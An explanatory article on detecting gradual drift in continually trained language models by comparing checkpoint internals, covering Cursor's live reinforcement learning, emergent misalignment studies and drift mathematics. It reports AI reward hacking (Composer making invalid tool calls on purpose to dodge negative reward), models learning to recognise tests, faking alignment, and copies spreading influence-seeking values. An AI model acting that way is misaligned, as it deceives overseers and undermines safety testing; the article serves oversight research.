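# Detecting gradual changes in a continually trained model's internal reasoning by comparing its versions

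## What continual learning and model diffing are

Continual learning is learning that continues while an AI system is in use and persists, so that one exchange alters how the system responds in later ones. Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model, often by their internal workings, to find and explain their differences. Suppose a company tests a language model, releases it and lets it keep learning. Some months later, its customers are using a model that nobody has tested in full, although no single change looked large. Comparing the internals of the tested version with those of the current one might reveal this gradual change, including any change in how the model reaches its answers, but how well that would work is an open question.

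### The parts of a model

A large language model is a long calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI publication Transformer, describes a weight as the number that controls how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them. After that, they stay the same whatever text the model reads. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes inside its layers while it processes a particular input, so they depend on the text. For example, if a model's layers are 4,096 numbers wide, each layer produces 4,096 activations at every word of "The capital of France is". Replacing "France" with "Spain" changes many of those activations but none of the weights.

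A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment. A developer who saves one on Monday and another on Friday can run the same sentence through both and compare the activations. The *reference checkpoint* is the earlier version in such a comparison, usually the last one the developer tested in full. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model. For example, a hospital might train a general model on a few thousand medical dialogues. An *update* is any change to the weights, however small.

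Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It trains a small set of extra weights alongside them, called a *LoRA adapter*. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in A and B, about 0.4 per cent of the original count. This is convenient for comparing versions, because the whole change is contained in the product BA and you can remove it.

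A list of 4,096 activations marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a *direction* is a line through that space along which some property varies. To look for a refusal direction, a researcher could average the activations over a hundred requests that the model refuses, do the same for a hundred that it answers, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length one gives a vector r. For any new text with activations h, the dot product r·h measures how far along the line that text lies. The vector is only a candidate for the refusal direction, because it may well track weapons instead if the refused requests were mostly about weapons.

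### Three places where learning can be kept

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort continual learning by where the system keeps what it has learned:

- **In context.** Information builds up over the turns of one session and disappears when the session ends. A user tells a chatbot to write dates in the European style, and it does so until the user closes the chat.
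- **In an external store.** The system writes notes, files or database entries that it can read in later sessions, as the memory features of chatbots do. The weights stay fixed.
- **In the weights.** Experience after release changes the model's own parameters, and the change carries over to every later session.

A system can combine all three. It can also keep a separate store or separate weights for each user, or pool everyone's experience in one model.

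Pacchiardi and colleagues write z(s,t) for a system's internal state after turn t of session s. This state includes the system's weights, memories and previous inputs, and the system draws its answer to an input x from a distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). A frozen system's state stays at its starting value, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers for every user on every day, which is no longer guaranteed once the system learns.

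Weights are the main subject here, for a simple reason. Learning in context or in a store mostly leaves a record in text, which a person can at least try to read. Learning in the weights leaves a few billion slightly different numbers. (The boundary is a bit porous. A note from the store enters the model as text and shifts its activations, so one could also compare the same weights with and without the note.)

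### Learning after release, and who does it

Developers ordinarily train a model, freeze its weights, test the frozen copy and release it. To make a better model, they repeat the cycle and give the new version its own name and tests. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, puts the usual interval at "every few months". Pacchiardi and colleagues list benchmarks, long conversations, agent tasks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) as tests that developers run on the copy due for release and on variants such as one without safety training. Developers who work this way assume that the released copy will stay as it is, or at most that some user will fine-tune it.

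Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, works differently. It trains its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, on users' reactions to those suggestions. In Jain's simplified version of the training signal, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 25 per cent. The method needs reactions to the current model, because reactions to an earlier one no longer give an unbiased estimate of which way to adjust the weights. So Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users and collect their reactions before the next training step. In September 2025, one round took an hour and a half to two hours.

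Cursor has since extended this to Composer, the model that writes and edits code on request. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), each round begins with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, computes an adjustment to all the model's weights, tests the result for serious regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. A round takes about five hours, so a year at that pace would produce about 1,750 updates. Each update passes tests, but tests that fit into a five-hour cycle are presumably much less thorough than those before a named release.

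So at least one large deployed language model, Cursor's Composer, learns from its users by updating its weights. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, starts from the open weights of the large model Kimi 2.5. Whether Cursor's loop is continual learning as Pacchiardi and colleagues define it is debatable, since they exclude new version releases and want adaptation that is continuous and autonomous. But the loop turns user reactions into new weights several times a day, so it is much closer to what they study than to a release every few months.

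General assistants do not appear to be trained continually. Transformer reported around the turn of 2026 that the weights of frontier models are frozen once deployed, and that what Claude appears to remember about a user is text in a separate database. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, from November 2026, still treats the knowledge in Google's models as fixed at a cutoff date. Companies may train their next release on conversations with the last one, but that is the ordinary release cycle, with a full round of tests in between.

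Researchers are still trying to store new learning in the weights. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) observe that existing models cannot move what they pick up in context into their long-term parameters. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, they propose a scheduled offline phase in which the model stops taking input, copies recent information into previously dormant parameters, and then trains on examples it has generated itself. Google presented the method as research in October 2026, and no product is known to use it.

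In a more drastic case, described in a November 2026 preprint, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a best gain of 6.6 percentage points on held-out maths problems, with no independent replication. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not accumulate.

Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory sells automatic retraining of open models on feedback from a customer's own use, and that its clients include the legal-software firm Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that memory-based continual learning will spread first. It describes routine weight updates as a problem of trust as much as of tools, because a team would need good answers on forgetting, poisoned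 data, auditing and rollback before allowing them.

### Reviewing a model by its changes

When a programmer changes a large program, a reviewer reads only the lines added or removed, which a tool lists in a "diff". *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, applies this idea to models. It suggests that one might review a model's safety by looking at how it has changed from a version already in use.

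Unlike a changed line of code, which a reviewer can read, a weight that has moved from 0.0132 to 0.0129 has no meaning by itself. A round of training like Composer's also adjusts all the weights at once, so a list of the changed numbers would be as long as the model. Model diffing therefore has to translate the raw differences into something a person can interpret, and most of the research is about that step.

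Lindsey and colleagues trace the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team, which set it out in 2018, and to a talk by the team's leader, Chris Olah, at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019. The phrase reached a wider public that November through *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which the researcher Evan Hubinger posted as evhub (2019). Hubinger wrote the post's remark on model diffing, which people sometimes credit to Olah, and he warns that the post gives his own interpretation of Olah's views. The post describes model diffing as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts, and suggests using it to track how a model changes during training. The comparison with software came later, in the 2024 note, which made the term popular, according to LessWrong's *Model Diffing*. LessWrong also records a narrower usage, in which the term covers only the study of internal changes introduced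 by fine-tuning.

The early formulation is closer to continual learning than much of the later work, because Hubinger had in mind an overseer who follows a model through training. The 2024 note compared a finished model with its base model, in the hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model as it was. It cited earlier findings that fine-tuned models largely reuse the mechanisms of their base. Those findings are encouraging for one round of fine-tuning, but they don't establish that most of the model stays the same after hundreds of updates.

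### What "subtle" can mean

People who worry about subtle changes in a model can mean quite different kinds of change, and a method that detects one kind may miss another.

A change can be **small at each update**. Cursor's Composer is a mild example. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and training taught it to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since code it never wrote could not lower its reward. Any one such question is unobjectionable, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing falls steeply if nothing is done. They happened to be monitoring a statistic that showed the decline, so they could change the reward without looking inside the model.

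A change can also be **confined to rare inputs**. For example, after an update, a coding model might write insecure code only for files that mention one particular company. A single large update could cause this, and averages over ordinary requests would hardly move. Comparing activations could miss it too, because activations exist only for the texts that somebody runs. If no test text mentions the company, the internals may look as normal as the outputs. The weights differ whatever text anyone runs, which is one advantage of comparing them directly, even though they are harder to read.

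Finally, a change can be **invisible in outputs**: the model gives the same answers as before and computes them in another way. Here the case for looking inside is strongest, and so is the need to be careful about what one has seen. (The worst case would presumably combine all three, a slow drift in how a model handles a rare kind of request, with no trace yet in what it writes.)

### The same refusal for a different reason

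Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get into a neighbour's email account. At the reference checkpoint, the assistant refuses, and the refusal depends on an internal representation of harm to the neighbour. After some months of updates, it still refuses in the same words. But training in those months rewarded refusals mainly in conversations that looked like tests, and the refusal now depends on a representation of "this looks like a test". The assistant's behaviour on this request hasn't changed, but its cognition has, where "cognition" means only the computation that leads from input to output. The difference will show in behaviour only on harmful requests that don't look like tests, which the old version would refuse and the new one might not.

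Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's internal state, which is everything in the system that affects its answers, from its behavioural profile, a much simpler description of what the system can do and what it tends to do. Many states can share one profile, as the two versions of the assistant would if their profiles were based only on tests. They prefer to evaluate the profile because the state has too many dimensions, most of those dimensions do not correspond to recognisable features of behaviour, and the states of different systems are not comparable. The last objection is much weaker for two checkpoints of the same model, which have the same layers and a common history, but the other two still apply.

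To compare activations in the email example, a researcher runs a fixed set of texts through both checkpoints. For each text, the researcher records the activations h_ref and h_new at some layer and projects their difference onto a direction r that supposedly represents harm, r·(h_new − h_ref). Suppose the value along r falls from 6 to 2. Concluding from this measurement that the assistant "no longer refuses because of the harm" is an inference, and it can fail in several ways. The direction may have tracked the topic of hacking all along. The later model may represent harm along a slightly different direction, so that the old r misses it. Or the fall may be real but have no effect, because nothing later in the network uses the value.

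Researchers can test more directly whether a refusal depends on the direction r by removing the component along r from the model's activations as it runs. If the reference checkpoint then complies but the later one still refuses, the later checkpoint's refusal probably no longer depends on r, though the test doesn't show what it depends on instead. These methods don't let researchers read the model's reasoning as they would read an argument. Many models write a chain of thought before answering that can be read that way, but it is output, so a comparison of outputs can already cover it.

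In the Anthropic note, Lindsey and colleagues found it easier to measure differences between two models than to interpret them. They trained a crosscoder, a small network that gives two models one shared dictionary of *features* (learned directions that one can often give a meaning), on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, roughly half a per cent. The researchers could not readily interpret most of these features, and they describe the clear examples they present as cherry-picked. A few thousand shared features pointed in clearly different directions in the two models. The researchers suspect that in these cases the finished model uses an old concept in a new way, as in the email example, but they did not investigate this in depth. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up by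 Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on a large share of inputs and to mix several meanings, which makes the features that distinguish two versions unusually hard to interpret.

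## Arguments that learning after release calls for internal comparison

Three claims support comparing the internals of different versions of a model that keeps learning after release. A safety test covers only the version tested. Later learning can change what the model tends to do without anyone intending it. The change may also appear inside the model before it appears in its answers. Few deployed systems learn this way yet, so people mostly defend these claims with hypothetical examples and evidence from ordinary fine-tuning.

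### How a test result goes out of date

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before its release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, can give only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so the evaluators' report may be wrong six months later.

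CodeBot may simply have learned more. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and training on those conversations makes it better at exploiting vulnerabilities.

CodeBot's refusals may also have weakened. Suppose it refuses a hundred requests, the users all insist that they are security professionals, and ninety of them are telling the truth. If the training signal is user satisfaction, giving in pleases the ninety, so the next update makes giving in a little more likely. The Initiative describes the model as learning a statistical pattern that people who push back usually turn out to be legitimate. But the problem seems worse, because giving in also pleases the ten liars. A signal that measures only satisfaction would reward giving in even if most of the users were lying.

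Or CodeBot may have learned to recognise tests. Red-teamers tend to ask formal, systematic questions, and the model might become more cautious with those than with casual ones. Repeating the earlier tests would then give the same results even if the model's behaviour with ordinary users had changed.

A model plainly picks up knowledge from its training data. The evidence that refusals erode comes from fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites several studies in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour, and calls this a structural property of fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats it as a kind of forgetting, in which training for a new task disturbs parameters that safe behaviour depends on. Neither finding shows how fast refusals would erode in a product whose developer mixes safety examples into every update.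 The idea that a model would learn from its users to recognise tests is more speculative, and the Initiative introduces it with "perhaps".

Test results can become outdated even without continual learning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Providers can switch a model name to a newer version, so the likely cause is an ordinary update that users could not easily notice.

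This also matters for regulation, much of which assumes a finished product. A legal analysis in Lawfare discusses what happens if a pharmaceutical company or university lab uses a model in a way that slowly adds to the model's capabilities. Rules tied to what the model could do when it first went on sale might not cover those additions. The Initiative's proposed remedies include limits on drift and logs of updates. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* similarly objects that many technical methods assume one unchanging base model.

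Developers could respond by testing more often, as Cursor already does for Composer. Where all users share one model, this requires one round of tests per update. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing after every adaptation would be ideal, but consider it infeasible when adaptation is frequent and specific to each user. If 10,000 customers each had a copy that updated daily, the developer would have 10,000 new versions to test every day. It would have just as many versions to compare internally, so internal comparison would help only if each comparison took far less work than a round of tests.

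The Initiative also objects to constant testing because the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them. A developer can mostly avoid this by keeping test conversations out of the training data. Outside evaluators who test the public product would have to trust the developer to do so.

### Training data that nobody chose

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, goes further than CodeBot. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways a system's goals could change after release. "Goals" here can simply mean whatever a system reliably works towards across many situations.

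The most straightforward route is through training data. Before release, a developer can select the tasks it trains a model on, remove those that reward bad behaviour, and add examples of good behaviour. After release, the data is whatever the work produces, and the model learns to do well on whatever measure is used for its job. The post compares this to how people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and people who work in sales often become better at manipulation. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI.

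A model that became pushier in a sales job would be a problem, but one predictable from the job. Narrow training that changed the model's behaviour everywhere would be more worrying. In a harmless example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, developers rewarded a model for a "nerdy" conversational personality and it began to mention goblins more often.

The harmful version is called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, with no other instruction, and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers said that AI should enslave humanity. Training had little effect when the researchers presented the same code as educational, so the code alone doesn't explain the result, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. The misaligned models in the original research scored 47.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether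 a model repeats common falsehoods. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) contrasts this figure with the much smaller effect in some of its own models.

Researchers have since repeated the experiment many times. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training GPT-4o on insecure code increased misalignment on all six benchmarks tested, including by 23.1 percentage points for deception, 19.5 for TruthfulQA and 13.4 for the study's own alignment benchmark. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested models from four families by asking each of the original study's eight open-ended questions 30 times. Alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four. One of these models has 397 billion parameters, so the effect is not confined to small models.

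But the size of the effect varies widely. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. According to Kaplan, another study found that nine open models gave misaligned answers 0.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent without the training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned rate of Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7 per cent. These studies used different questions and scoring, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but the wide range suggests that nobody could predict with much confidence how a new stream of data would affect a new model.

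### From planted data to a live product

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately chose bad data and trained on it once. Users' conversations, by contrast, would be mostly harmless and would arrive over months. In his own experiment, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful, from none to all. Llama 3.1 8B became steadily worse as the share grew, and so did Qwen3.5-9B when he switched off its step-by-step reasoning. Diluting the bad data weakened the effect in these models, but the result doesn't show what a small share would do if it kept arriving for a year.

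Reward hacking is closer to what a deployed model might learn. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose study Kaplan summarises, found that a model which learned to cheat in real coding environments became misaligned on six evaluations, including ones for sabotage and pretending to be aligned.

Composer has learned to cheat in production. Besides its habit of putting off risky edits, it has exploited tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because those attempts would never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

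Together, MacDiarmid's result and Composer's trick suggest how an everyday product could plausibly come to misbehave more generally. But Jackson and colleagues do not report that Composer became worse in any other respect, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study in which fine-tuning on reward hacking produced weak or no emergent misalignment in two Qwen models.

These experiments show that a model retrained to remove misalignment can pass a repeat of the same test and still be misaligned in other settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell to nearly zero. With a coding-related system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), however,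 it still gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly found that after further safety training on chat-style prompts, their model looked aligned in chat evaluations but remained misaligned when it acted as an agent.

Frequent retesting is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, at least if each round repeats the same tests. Developers may not have to look inside the model to find what those tests miss, since the researchers in both studies found the remaining misalignment by testing behaviour in another setting. But they knew which setting to try because they knew what had gone wrong in training. A developer who has made thousands of updates from users' data might not know what went wrong, and so might not know which setting to test.

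The third post offers one remedy with cautious optimism. Developers could continue *character training*, which strengthens the values and personality they want the assistant to have, with a small amount before each day's redeployment. Continual learning might even help, because developers could correct a new kind of failure within hours of seeing it instead of waiting for the next release. Cursor's repairs are a modest example of this.

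### Reflection, and spread between copies

A system's goals might also change without bad data, if it thinks about its own values and revises them. The post borrows the term *value systematization* from the researcher Richard Ngo, for the process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's main example is a person who starts from ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about total welfare. Some of the results would strike most people as good, such as more concern for animals, and others as atrocious.

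A language model may reconsider its values because they conflict. Its developers may have told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and eventually it meets a case in which it can't be all three. It may then rank one above the others. Developers may also want the model to reflect on its values. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and genuinely endorse them. Or the model may change its mind about a fact on which a value rests. If it values conscious welfare and then becomes convinced that consciousness is an illusion, it has to decide what, if anything, it still values.

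A continual learner can keep the conclusions it reaches through reflection, which a model with no memory loses when the chat ends. This is the link between reflection and learning after release. The argument's weak point is the inference that reflection will change a model's goals. A model can think hard about how to reach a goal without questioning the goal, and values firmly instilled by training may survive even if the model does question them.

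Other AI safety researchers answered a small survey about this for the sequence. Eight of nine respondents expected continual learners built on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected early transformative ones (roughly, those able to do the work of most full-time jobs) to undergo significant goal drift as a result. These counts deserve little weight, because the respondents were hand-picked, the sequence describes the survey as fairly low-effort, and it was revised considerably after the respondents had read it. Still, even people who already worry about AI safety are far from agreed that reflection would lead to drift.

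The remaining route is spread from one running copy of a model to another, which at present mostly requires human help. The post cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopt and that encourage users to summon them in new chats and post the necessary prompts online. Spread between copies that share a memory or a stream of weight updates would not need a human. Several coding agents working from one shared instruction file are already a small-scale example.

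The post also relies on an argument by Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research. If a few of many copies come to value long-term influence, those few have a reason to pass their values on and the others don't. Over time, influence-seeking values should therefore become more common than one would expect from how few copies first held them. This selection argument requires no large initial change, but it does require that copies can affect what other copies learn, which a developer can restrict.

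### Learning that stays in text

All three routes are much less alarming if the system keeps what it learns in files that people can read, as may well happen. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as managing context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists existing methods: searchable document stores, summaries of past conversations, instruction files that a coding agent loads at the start of each session, and agents trained to condense their own working notes. Whoever finds a harmful note can delete it. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery, and adds that nobody knows how to do it reliably.

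*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* strongly favours text memories for this reason. A filter can check what the agent kept rather than everything it saw, and if the agent strays too far from the version that evaluators tested, its developer can remove the memories. The post calls updates *unbounded* when an agent can drift arbitrarily far from that version, and expresses hope that companies will not release agents with unbounded updates to the public.

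If a model's learning is stored only as text, model diffing has much less to compare, because the weights of any two versions are identical. Safety tests can still stop being valid, though, since an agent with several months of notes may behave quite differently from the same agent with an empty folder. Evaluators can't easily write realistic notes in advance, because real ones record a long series of events that led to one another. Files are also easier to copy than weights, so an agent trying to reproduce its personality elsewhere could do so more easily.

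*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers whether learning through text is enough. It supports the view that it is with an analogy to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. But it also argues that learning from context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while learning in the weights could form new ones. The third post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who believes that language models can't invent one new field after another by any method, and that if he is wrong, they will need weight updates to do it. On his view, the pressure to change weights would be greatest for the hardest research tasks. The third post suggests that companies would then probably keep agents with changing weights mostly in-house and release tested snapshots.

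Weight updates can be reversed too, if the developer saves every checkpoint. With 1,750 checkpoints from a year like Composer's, the developer could find in about eleven tests which update introduced a lasting fault, by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. This works only if somebody has noticed the fault and has a test for it, and if the fault arrived in one update. If the model got slightly worse in each of several hundred updates, no single update is responsible, and going back far enough means discarding most of what the model has learned.

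### How urgent the problem is

Experts disagree about when general-purpose models will learn continually. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doesn't expect a solution within the next few years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In the survey for the LessWrong sequence, five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread continual learners within three years below 50 per cent, including three who put it below 30. Estimates for the same forecasting question differed by as much as 70 percentage points. Two respondents took the survey's definition to require weight updates, so the respondents may not all have been forecasting the same thing.

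Serving costs are another reason to doubt that personal weight updates will arrive soon. Providers save a lot of money by processing many users' requests together with one set of weights. Giving each user separate weights would reduce that saving, so *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects the first uses to be updates shared by many users or custom versions for large companies.

Cursor's products fit that expectation and show that a company can already run the whole loop commercially. Companies have a real incentive to do so. Jackson and colleagues report that after training on live use, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Training can change behaviour much more than that. According to Jain, the Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions after its online training, and users accepted 28 per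 cent more of those it made.

Both are narrow coding tools, and Cursor can test each new version before it replaces the last, so they are very different from an assistant that rewrites itself for each user. But Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would multiply the number of models to check.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in safeguard, because real users complain when a model cheats. That seems right for the tricks they describe, where Composer did less than the user wanted. But complaints would not help with CodeBot's eroding refusals, because a user who gets the exploit code he asked for has no reason to complain.

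### Why look inside

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares today's evaluations to a driving test for a car that keeps modifying itself afterwards. An inspector could check whether the brakes are still connected instead of repeating the test. For a model, this would mean finding the internal mechanisms that produce refusals and checking that they survive each update. If fifty features implement refusal, an inspector would need to watch only those fifty rather than test an unlimited number of possible harmful requests. Such checks might also take little enough compute to run on every batch of updates.

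The Initiative's boldest claim is that internal checks could give early warning. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activations along a harm direction exceed 3, and harmful requests in the test set score between 5 and 7 at the reference checkpoint. A few months later, they score between 3.5 and 5.5. The model still refuses every one, so the refusal count is unchanged, but the internal measurement shows that most of the safety margin has gone. Internals could therefore change before behaviour does, but whether this happens in real models has to be tested. One study that Kaplan cites found internal and behavioural drift at about the same point in training. Even in the invented example, a tester who could see the model's probability of refusing, and not only its final answer, might notice the decline without examining the model's internals.

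Kaplan reports a case in which a model's internals changed while its answers did not. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. Its internal readings, however, shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Its answers worsened only at 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced visibly worse answers at the lower shares too, so a better behavioural test would also have revealed the change. The internal readings gave a reason to suspect that the normal test was missing something.

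Other results suggest that such readings can carry over from one version to the next. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts and on the evaluation prompts overlapped to a moderate or high degree, so a developer might notice a harmful change without running the texts that caused it. In the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and financial advice, steering the misaligned model with an honesty direction from the original raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2 per cent to between 74.6 and 79.4, depending on the method. The researchers concluded that the training had not rotated that direction. This gives some support for measuring a later checkpoint along an old direction, but the evidence comes from a single round of fine-tuning, and a direction can still work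 for steering after the model has stopped using it in the same way.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that continual learning might change what a model counts as harm or deception. CodeBot's refusal mechanism could then be intact, with all fifty features in place, but fail to activate for a certain request because the model now classifies it as routine maintenance. Checking that the mechanism exists would miss this change. Detecting it would require running the same requests through both versions and comparing how each represents them before the refusal mechanism comes into play.

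The Initiative accepts that the tools for any of this are missing, since existing interpretability methods mostly describe a fixed model. It calls for "differential interpretability", which would amount to applying model diffing to a long series of versions and could establish whether a safety-relevant feature is still present after the last million updates.

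## The mathematics of small changes that add up

Any method that compares checkpoints has to reduce many thousands of changed activations to a few numbers, pick an earlier version to compare with, and decide how large those numbers must be to justify investigation. Fairly simple geometry and statistics limit how well such a method can work, whichever part of the model it examines.

### Measuring drift

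As in the email example, the developer runs the same texts, called *fixed inputs*, through every checkpoint. For a text x, let h₀(x) be the reference checkpoint's activations at some layer, and let h_t(x) be the activations at the same place after t updates. The *drift* on that text is the difference h_t(x) − h₀(x). Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, which compares three ways of training new knowledge into a language model, expresses drift over the whole set as a percentage:

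relative drift = √( Σ‖h_t(x) − h₀(x)‖² / Σ‖h₀(x)‖² )

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v, and the sums run over all the texts. If every text's activations had length 40 at the reference checkpoint and each has since moved by 2, the relative drift is 5 per cent.

The percentage measures change in the activations, so a drift of 100 per cent doesn't mean that the model has lost all its knowledge. For a single text, let ρ be the length of the new activation vector divided by the length of the old one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Then the square of the relative drift is exactly (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c). The first term comes from the change in length and the second from the change in direction. If the length stays the same, turning the vector by 8 degrees gives a drift of about 14 per cent, and turning it by 60 degrees gives 100 per cent.

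### How the steps add up

Write v_j for the change that update number j makes to a text's activations. The total drift after T updates is simply v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T, because every intermediate checkpoint cancels out. The squared length of that sum is

‖h_T − h₀‖² = Σ‖v_j‖² + 2 Σ v_a·v_b

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different updates. The first sum depends only on how large the steps are. The second depends on whether they point the same way.

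Suppose every step has length s. If the steps all point in the same direction, the total drift is Ts, so it grows in proportion to the number of updates. If every step is perpendicular to the others, the second sum is zero and the total drift is s√T. Random steps behave like this on average. If each step reverses the one before, the drift returns to zero after every second update.

After 50 updates of 2 per cent each, measured relative to the size of the reference, total drift is 100 per cent if the updates are aligned and about 14 per cent if they are perpendicular to one another. An alarm set to trigger when neighbouring checkpoints differ by more than 5 per cent never goes off in either case. With the same threshold, an alarm that compares each checkpoint with the fixed reference goes off at the third aligned update, when drift reaches 6 per cent, or at the seventh perpendicular one, when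 it reaches 5.3 per cent.

Real training probably falls somewhere in between. CodeBot's users reward it for giving in every day, which pushes it in a consistent direction, but the mix of users also varies from day to day, which pushes it in directions that don't repeat. If the average cosine between pairs of steps is c, the squared drift after T steps of size s is s²[T + T(T − 1)c], so even slight alignment greatly increases the drift over a long chain. At Composer's pace of about 1,750 updates a year, steps of 0.1 per cent would add up to 4.2 per cent in a year if they were perpendicular, and to 18 per cent if their average cosine were 0.01.

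That alignment becomes visible only when the steps are added up. Comparing two updates isn't enough, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so 0.01 looks like chance.

Wu divides the squared total drift by the sum of the squared steps to find out whether the steps reinforce or cancel each other. The ratio is 1 for perpendicular steps, T for T equal steps in the same direction, and below 1 if the steps cancel on balance. It was below 1 under all three training methods in Wu's experiments. A ratio of 1 can also occur when aligned and opposed pairs of steps offset each other.

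A developer can track how closely each update aligns with the accumulated drift without storing any activations. Suppose the drift was 10 per cent yesterday and today's step has length 2 per cent. If today's drift is 10.2 per cent, the step was almost exactly perpendicular to the accumulated drift. If today's drift is 11.5 per cent, the cosine between them is (0.115² − 0.10² − 0.02²) / (2 × 0.10 × 0.02), or about 0.7, and the model is mostly continuing in the same direction.

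### Choosing the reference checkpoint

Comparing a checkpoint with the previous one works well for catching sudden changes, and it identifies the update responsible. Detecting gradual change requires a fixed reference, but legitimate learning also moves activations away from that reference. If CodeBot learns a new programming language, its activations on code in that language should change. If they moved by 2 per cent per update, the 5 per cent alarm would go off within seven updates and might then stay on permanently, whether or not anything was wrong.

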